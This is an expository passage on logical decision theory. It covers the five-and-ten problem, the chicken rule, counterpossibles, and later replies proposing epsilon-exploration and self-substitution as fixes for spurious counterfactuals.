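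The trouble comes from the chicken rule, which modal UDT follows implicitly. Under this rule, the agent takes an action wherever PA seems to prove that it doesn't, which prevents PA from actually proving this. The agent can then use PA to evaluate an action it doesn't take, but only in situations that contain a supposed proof that it doesn't take that action. Fallenstein calls these "impossible possible worlds". In most decision problems the supposed proof has no effect on the payoff, but here the world program searches for exactly that proof and gives a payoff of 0 if it finds it.

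This world differs from the rigged problems that Fallenstein had already discussed, called "evil" problems, in which an agent loses for taking the same action as some fixed program. Every agent loses on the evil problem built from its own code, although a very simple program that takes a different action wins. The proofs and intuition agree on that problem, because if the agent had returned a different action, the fixed program would have returned it too, and the agent would still have lost. In the world above, the proofs and intuition disagree, and the definition gives no sign of this.

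A stronger theory helps in some cases. If the agent searches in PA+1 while the world uses PA, and it tests action 1 first, it takes action 1 and gets 10. If it tests action 2 first, it still gets 5, however many further consistency axioms it has. In that case it takes action 2 at all the early stages, so by the time it tries action 1, "A() is not 1" counts as provable and the payoff is 0. Fallenstein also notes that one could construct a similar problem for each stronger theory.

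Another repair, from the comments on *Third-person counterfactuals*, is to allow extra true premises such as "PA is consistent" when working out what an action leads to. This doesn't change the result for the original agent. With that premise, PA can prove that the agent takes action 2 and therefore doesn't take action 1, so the definition gives no answer. Without the premise, the answer is still 0.

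### Proof search compared with diagrams

Diagrams can represent the cut between an action and its causes, so one might try to extend them to logical dependence. Soares and Fallenstein compare this approach with proof search. They call a counterfactual with a logically impossible premise a "counterpossible", and note that some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, many people would accept that a proof of P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, would endanger the cryptography that protects the internet. They might still accept this after someone proved that P and NP differ, even though in formal logic a false premise implies anything.

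For a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the diagram needs a node for the program A(), with arrows to both players' actions. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1. Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles to doing this in general.

The first difficulty is drawing the diagram, which requires recognising that two machines run the same program, perhaps in different programming languages or with deliberately obscured code. Partial copies are harder. One example is an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent should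 therefore cooperate, but the diagram shows this only if it has a separate node for the opponent's randomness.

The second obstacle is working out what else changes when the node changes. An opponent that copies the agent is clearly affected. It is much less clear whether the change affects a program that never refers to the agent but whose output correlates with the agent's, or one that relies on a rough model of the agent.

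Soares and Fallenstein say that proof search avoids the first obstacle altogether. The world program already contains the agent in some form, and a proof about the payoff identifies the agent implicitly, so nobody has to find it or draw a boundary around it. The theory then fits into a few lines of code. Proof search leaves the second obstacle to the formal system, which follows every logical connection. The drawback, as the 2015 counterexample shows, is that PA follows connections back to an action's causes as readily as forward to its effects.

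They list several things that are still missing. They accept the need for a halting oracle because they want to define a good choice, not write a practical program. They are more concerned that the method works only if the right proof exists. It may not exist in a world with chance events, or if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

They are also troubled by how the method evaluates other programs. For example, it recommends Med to the program that always picks Low. The guarantee they cite from Benson-Tilsen covers only an agent that reasons about itself. Fallenstein's definition of "leads to" improves on this by giving no answer for High and Med, since PA proves that the program picks neither. But a person watching the program could usually estimate what the best option would have yielded, and the definition gives no such estimate.

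The problem also arises with expected utility, because an action the agent won't take has probability 0. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a program returns something other than its actual output, and how that failure affects other statements. They aren't sure that the question is meaningful or that a satisfactory general method exists.

### Replies from 2018 on

In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader asked why a formal agent should struggle with the five-and-ten problem when people don't. Demski answered that people may well have absurd beliefs about the option they reject. Someone who knows they will take the 10 might imagine they would have to be blind to take the 5. This does no harm, because they take the 10 anyway. A formal agent can have equally absurd beliefs about the 10 and so take the 5.

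A reader called Gurkenglas proposed giving every action a probability of at least ε, where ε is a positive number smaller than any ordinary fraction. Suppose the agent proves that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0. It takes the 5 with probability 1 − ε and expects 5 − 5ε. But it gets 5 + 5ε on average, since the 10 really pays 10. The spurious proof no longer makes itself true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

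Garrabrant replied that this works only because the agent's random choice is separate from everything else. He described two agents with the same code who each choose between the two bills and get nothing if their choices differ. Each agent ignores proofs about its own action because it always has some chance of doing something else. But it might still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the 5, and then match it. Gurkenglas answered that the twin has its own ε, so the agent can't prove what the twin will do either. Garrabrant argued more broadly that a private source of randomness gives the agent a causal counterfactual that the designer has built in. This makes the agent more like a causal decision theorist and leaves the logical question open.

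He also identified a weakness in the chicken rule. Its inventors assumed a system that proves everything its theorems imply. A prover without this property might never prove "I take the 5" but still prove "I take the 5 and 1+1=2". That wouldn't trigger the rule, so the spurious argument could still succeed.

In early 2023 a LessWrong user rediscovered the chicken rule and offered it as a solution to spurious counterfactuals. For each action, the program applies the rule only until it finds a proof of a payoff. The user claimed only that this rules out spurious proofs that begin by refuting the action, and suggested searching somewhat further, for example 100 more steps. Excluding every short false payoff would require a longer search, as with Nesov's finite diagonal step.

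According to the 2023 post, the agent works out what follows if the world it is already in is the one where it takes the action. It doesn't imagine a different world, so it isn't considering a counterfactual in the traditional sense. On this reading, the agent needs no theory of impossible worlds. But the reading doesn't help with Fallenstein's problem, where PA proves that the agent gets 0 if it takes the action, and the agent loses 5 by relying on that proof.

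*A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* drops the implication instead. For each action, the agent constructs a modified version of itself that simply takes that action, and proves what utility that version would get. The post gives the example of a professor who considers slashing the tyres of his own car. If he reasons that a smart person like him would do it only for a good reason, he may conclude that it would turn out well. He can avoid this mistake by asking what would happen to a professor who just does it.

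The substitution works for the five-and-ten problem, but a commenter pointed out that it is basically the intervention that causal decision theory uses. An update to the post acknowledges a similar drawback in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends on the program's own. The agent considers modified versions of itself that always take the same action. The opponent wouldn't cooperate with any of those, so the agent defects.

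A commenter on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* suggested that an agent could decide without working out the consequences of the actions it rejects. The agent would assume that a certain decision of its own is provable and try to prove that it wins. This replaces a scale of payoffs with winning and losing, and the commenter admitted that recovering maximisation would be difficult. The reply used Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay once in town. Showing that paying wins and refusing doesn't still requires specifying what the driver predicts about a traveller who would never pay.
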